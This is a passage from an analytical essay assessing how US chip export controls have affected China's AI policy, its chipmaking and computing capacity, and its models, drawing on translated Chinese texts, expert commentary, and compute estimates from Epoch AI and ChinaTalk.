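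The inference is weaker for Chinese companies. A government can want self-reliance for years while its factories keep buying foreign machines because they work better. Chinese equipment makers needed customers to improve their machines, but few customers wanted the machines as they were. The October 2022 controls gave factories a commercial reason to accept inferior Chinese machines, since the supply of foreign ones might stop. One American chip executive told CSIS that Beijing did not even need a policy against American chips, because Washington's actions were frightening enough. If so, the controls sped up a switch the government had long wanted, through thousands of purchasing decisions that official documents don't record.

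The government also pushed companies to use Chinese chips. Xi asked executives at a crane manufacturer whether all the chips in their crane were made locally, and officials pressed carmakers, which at the time got only 5 percent of their chips from Chinese factories. On July 31, 2025, the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and its notice mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Press reports in the following weeks described officials telling companies to avoid Nvidia's products. Officials usually give such instructions privately, so a translation project has no documents to work from.

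### The Politburo's AI sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders, regularly holds study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. State media publish a summary, but ChinaTalk points out that neither the discussion nor the lecturer's slides are released. AI has been the subject twice, on October 31, 2018 and April 25, 2025.

In DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi asked for core AI technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands" and listed uses for AI in schools, hospitals, housing, elder care and public security. The text does not mention chips or use the term self-reliance. A later account, translated by CSET as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has self-reliance in its headline. Xi told officials to concentrate on "high-end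 microchips and foundational software". He still wanted applications, now mostly in industry, and proposed to support AI through government purchasing and other policies.

Some of the difference between the 2018 and 2025 sessions reflects what China's leaders were willing to say in public, so it doesn't show that US controls put chips on the agenda in between. The 2018 session took place six months after the ZTE ban, when the leaders were already alarmed about chips, yet its public summary doesn't mention them. State media were also managing what foreigners read. CSIS reports that their international editions removed every use of "self-reliance" from another of Xi's speeches that year.

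Xi called for an AI system that is *zizhu kekong*, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". An English reader could take that to mean a machine that runs itself, but DigiChina explains in an editor's note to its 2025 forum that the phrase means independence from troublesome foreign suppliers or interference. CSET's text also lacks a sentence in which Xi admits to shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies. That sentence appears in the newsletter Sinocism's translation of the version from the state broadcaster's evening news, and it explains the next line, about facing disparities.

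Two of the forum's contributors tied the 2025 text to US controls. Triolo called the passage on chips "a direct response" to the fear of falling behind and to US policies such as the diffusion rule. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, listed US-led chip controls as a pressure alongside economic volatility and the need for technical breakthroughs. Neville thought many governments were reacting to the same conditions and warned against treating China as a special case. Webster's introduction also mentions the controls as background.

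Others stressed continuity. Loke concluded that DeepSeek's success had not changed the strategy, in which the state organizes and funds the work and companies find the breakthroughs. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018, given how much AI had changed. The summary does not mention generative AI, large language models or human-level general AI (AGI), and the lecturer specialized in older fields such as computer vision. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, focused on Xi's call for a "paradigm shift" in science. She expected Beijing to support AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms, whereas Loke did not think China was racing toward AGI.

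The contributors also disagreed about safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took Xi's reference to "unprecedented" risks, and the specific measures that followed, as a sign that regulation was imminent. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, agreed that the word was new for the leadership. But they were unsure that the speech would speed anything up, because standards agencies already had detailed plans.

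Toner's observation weakens any strong causal reading, because a message that barely changes is poor evidence of a response to recent events. Triolo can answer that the demand for chips did change, but the text names no country. Sinocism also saw a reply to the diffusion rule, but in the closing paragraph, where Xi offers to help developing countries, whose access to chips the rule would have rationed. Two informed readers trace different passages to the same American rule, so the link depends a good deal on the reader. Whatever its cause, the text had an effect inside China. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders hurried to show that they shared its priorities.

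### Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026

On July 17, 2026, Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He did not name Washington, but The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* interpreted the remark as aimed at it. KrASIA reported that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years.

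None of the five specialists in DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech connected it to the US chip controls. They focused mostly on safety, open models and China's appeal to other countries. Xi wanted to win over a foreign audience, and complaints about chip supply would have drawn attention to a weakness.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noticed that Xi spoke of "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable", but that can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati doubted that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean, and cited an essay in the Party's main theory journal that focused more on preserving human judgment and power. Lu saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", because Xi gave safety a prominent place instead of a brief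 mention near the end. She argued that Chinese leaders could treat the dangers of powerful models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but no longer can. She left open whether action would follow.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that Xi recommitted to open models even though rising risks and training costs give Chinese companies reasons to stop releasing them. She saw a strategic motive, since free Chinese models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati mentioned press reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open models, but could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of leaking know-how.

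Costigan, by then DigiChina's editor-at-large, argued that Xi's lines about respecting the diversity of civilizations were not aimed at Washington. Most countries have no leading AI company and may like the offer. She doubted that Beijing would honor it everywhere, and gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to reduce its dependence on China. Sacks reported from the conference, where officials spoke in careful language that companies would then try to interpret and align with. The smaller sessions she attended discussed practical questions about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), such as whether an agent should bear legal liability.

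### The draft controls of October 2026

Three months after Xi's speech, China moved to control its own exports of AI technology. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. They accepted public comments on the notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, until November 15. Effective immediately and until the final catalogue takes effect, the notice also requires a company to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. This requirement includes deals already under way.

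Rong (荣, 2026) describes the proposed export limits in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. China would ban exports of core technology from models trained on its most sensitive class of national data, and of high-performance agents built for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model has at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a place among the world's ten best. The abandoned US diffusion rule also used 10^26 operations as a threshold for model weights. The draft also covers some chip technology, including design methods for stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

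The draft exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects little effect on their open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is just as large but closed, so this exemption doesn't cover it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, so foreign customers can keep using Chinese models over the internet. The draft is so far consistent with Schaefer's reading of Xi's commitment to open models.

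In the official texts, the government gives reasons for the draft other than the US chip controls. In a statement quoted in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), the commerce ministry cited preventing misuse and keeping AI "under human control". It also said that the changes target no country and that it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Cui Fan came closer to linking the draft to the US controls when he told Global Times that certain countries, which he did not name, restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology.

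Rong points to a more specific cause, the case of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. The registration rule on foreign control covers this kind of sale. By July, regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter controls, according to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an automated summary of news reports.

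The Manus case explains the timing and much of the content better than the chip controls do. The chip controls may have contributed indirectly, by making it normal for a government to keep AI technology from a rival. But China also needed AI technology worth keeping, and it had much less of it in 2022. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, completed their registrations within a week of the notice, according to a commentary carried by 上游新闻, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What China's 'AI Ban' Is All About", 2026).

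## Measured effects on Chinese AI and chipmaking

Neither DigiChina, which works with texts and expert opinion, nor its contributors are known to have measured the controls' effects. The figures in this section come from outside researchers, mainly Epoch AI, which tracks the chips and data centers behind AI. Most are estimates with wide ranges, because Chinese buyers, smugglers and cloud companies have reasons to keep their numbers private.

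Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. The measure excludes memory, so an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, though it is arguably better for running a trained model.

### Foreign chips: bought, smuggled and rented

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, wherever it was.

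| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates and company filings |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and sales estimates |
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation |
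| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

More than four fifths of the lawfully bought computing power came from Nvidia's cut-down chips for China, the A800, H800 and H20. For the smuggled and rented chips, the analyst gave each unknown a range of plausible values and had a computer draw from them 200,000 times. The results depend heavily on the ranges. After US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme worth about $2.5 billion, the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

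ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The two analysts, who are colleagues, did not compare numbers until both had finished. The second analyst acknowledged that they could both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's total, which includes everything, is about 14 percent of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds, from customs records and Chinese production data, that about 10 percent of the computing power added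 since 2022 went to China and 72 percent to the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at 15 percent, using public data on more than 500 large systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound, because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

The estimate for smuggling has the widest range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other on reports about dealers in China. Publicly alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of which come from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling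 goes undetected. Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 percent is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries' customs services classify and trace goods.

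The H20 and H200 cases show that the effects of the controls depend heavily on both US and Chinese policy. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license to export them. The Financial Times later found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in about three months. When the US government relented in July, China restricted H20 imports, so the US controls cannot account for all of the shortage that followed.

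The US government's H200 approvals were potentially much larger. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the roughly 880,000 H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have matched Huawei's entire expected output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had estimated that exporting three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Few of these exports took place. If an H200 sells for about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter came to about 80,000 chips.

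### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia processors, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). Renting was generally lawful until November 2026. The suspicion of smuggling comes largely from a discrepancy that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. It is not publicly known where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

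At a Senate hearing on December 3, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about chip smuggling (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In July 2025, Nvidia had said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Engadget, *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

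Huang became more cautious about Megaspeed within two days. He told the House in a written statement that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his Senate statement, he said only that he had not believed it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate statement.

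Some reported details of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed look bad for Nvidia. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, relies on New York Times reporting that a new Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks after BIS tightened its rules on Chinese-headquartered companies in October 2023. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

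McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors strict controls, sees at least a massive compliance failure. But none of this proves that Nvidia knew of any diversion, and investigators have not settled the question. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. US officials also reportedly suspect that a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Huang has admitted a relationship, has ties to Chinese intelligence, but this is unproven. The hearings did not establish how many chips reached China, which is the most important number for judging the controls.

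### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data center

Huawei accounts for about three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia, using published chip specifications and estimates of how many chips each company would make.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship chip compared | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Peak speed at 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2 | 13.5 |
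| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly compensates by linking 384 chips into one system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But Huawei's software is less mature, so the gap in real use is probably wider than the gap in specifications.

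The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, whose export to China the United States has restricted since December 2024. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower, more plentiful memory and that about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. Huawei appears to have designed a product around the shortage, which is some of the best evidence that a specific control is working.

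Chinese factories are also behind in making processors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and Epoch doubts that China will build its own before 2030. The quality of China's existing machines is much harder to measure from outside.

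Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. The US Commerce Secretary told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch's later figure. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that a press report of 600,000 chips planned for 2026 supported the official number. Epoch now expects two and a half times the reported 600,000. The estimates may differ partly because some count only what Chinese factories can make. That would exclude the more than 2 million chips that, according to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained from TSMC by the end of 2024.

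Headlines about Chinese chips are often a poor measure of China's chipmaking progress. China's chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion in the first half of 2026, but rising memory prices inflated the total, and the average exported chip was worth about a dollar (James, 2026, *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*). The Chinese company Iluvatar says its newest chip beats Nvidia's H200, but only on selected metrics (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*). By mid-2025, Iluvatar had shipped only about 53,000 AI chips in total.

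Satellite images show the shortage. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat, and so how much power, each building could handle. They took blurred fan blades and water vapor as signs that a building was running. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to judge which chips were inside.

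The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because outsiders cannot see the chips. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites is a poor way to judge national totals, since China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, but it matters for training runs that need many chips in one place.

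*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Those figures cover every kind of data center. The US lead in power capacity, a little over two to one, is far smaller than its lead in AI chips, so electricity and buildings do not explain the chip gap.

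### DeepSeek, Kimi and the models

The best-known evidence against the controls is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released the following month. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, so V3 did not test Chinese hardware. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, of which V3 used less than 2 percent.

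SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western chips. By December 2026 this had begun to change. DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving a finished model is easier than training one, however, because it doesn't require thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing.

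Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as still needing technical scrutiny.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the strongest Chinese model that anyone can download. On December 3 it led all such models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In mid-November Artificial Analysis had ranked two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second overall. The index reduces many tests to one number and can't include unreleased models. But the best Chinese models are clearly much closer to the American ones than Huawei is to Nvidia.

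The shortage may matter more once a model has users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its programming interface after R1's release, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. But AI Frontiers cited media reports in 2025 that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centers owned by state companies. Everlyn and colleagues, however, call it a lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. A lack of chips could explain the gap, but so could low prices and free models.

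### Costs to American companies

Nvidia's clearest loss came from the H20. In May 2025 the company reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply commitments, since it had few other buyers for the chip. The gross loss of future sales was larger, given the $18 billion that Chinese customers had already spent, but Nvidia could sell other chips elsewhere. Calculating the net loss would require knowing how many of those buyers would otherwise have gone without chips.

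The effect on equipment makers is even harder to assess. Their sales rose for a time because Chinese factories stocked up on machines before new rules took effect and kept buying the older types that the rules allowed.

The controls could also cause American chipmakers to gradually lose the Chinese market to Chinese competitors. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power in 2025, at least on paper, during the pause in H20 exports. Supporters of sales to China say more American chips would slow Huawei down. IFP, a Washington think tank, disagrees, arguing that Huawei can't meet demand anyway and that Beijing will reserve customers for it whatever Nvidia sells. Outside China, AI Frontiers found only one announced export of Huawei AI chips by mid-2025, a deal for 3,000 in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later retracted.

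### Why the record supports opposed readings

A country can be very short of computing power and still produce excellent models, because a single training run uses a small part of the national total. Horinger alone has roughly 40 times the arithmetic speed of the cluster that trained V3. Chinese developers can also study published methods and concentrate their best chips in a few companies. A shortage should first limit things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve.

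Supporters of the controls can cite Huawei's 4 percent, and critics Kimi. Both sides have the numbers right, but they disagree about whether computing power will eventually determine who has the best models. Four years of data have not settled that question.

The other difficulty is that Chinese companies never had to rely on Chinese chips alone. In ChinaTalk's count, domestic production provides only about a third of their computing power. Their good models might mean that the controls don't matter much, or that the companies still had access to restricted chips. Rented chips are the largest category and were mostly lawful, so the rules themselves allowed much of this access. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are very useful for large training runs because data takes time to travel to and from China. That seems too strong, because a run inside one Malaysian data center hardly depends on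 its distance from Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

Measuring the effect of the controls would require a comparison with a China that had never faced them. For AI chips, this depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, given their budgets and whether Beijing would have pushed them toward Huawei anyway. For factories, the main unknown is what SMIC would have done with EUV machines, the first of which it would have received in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, with heavy state support. This is plausible, but it assumes SMIC would have mastered machines that Intel and Samsung have found difficult.

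Huawei's history is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. On paper, the AI chip it designed in 2019 was better than Nvidia's best at the time, and TSMC made it. After the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company made no new AI chips until 2024, McGuire says, and its 2024 chip was well behind Nvidia's. This is strong evidence that losing access to TSMC hurt Huawei. But the cutoff came in 2020, under rules aimed only at Huawei, so the damage can't be attributed to the October 2022 controls.

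Another approach compares types of chip within China. Chinese companies have expanded quickly in older kinds of chip, where they can buy most of the machines they need, and slowly in advanced AI chips, where they can't. The controls probably explain some of that difference. But advanced chips are also much harder to make, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

Better records would at least narrow the ranges of estimates for smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. License applications under the November 2026 remote-access rule should give BIS some of this information.
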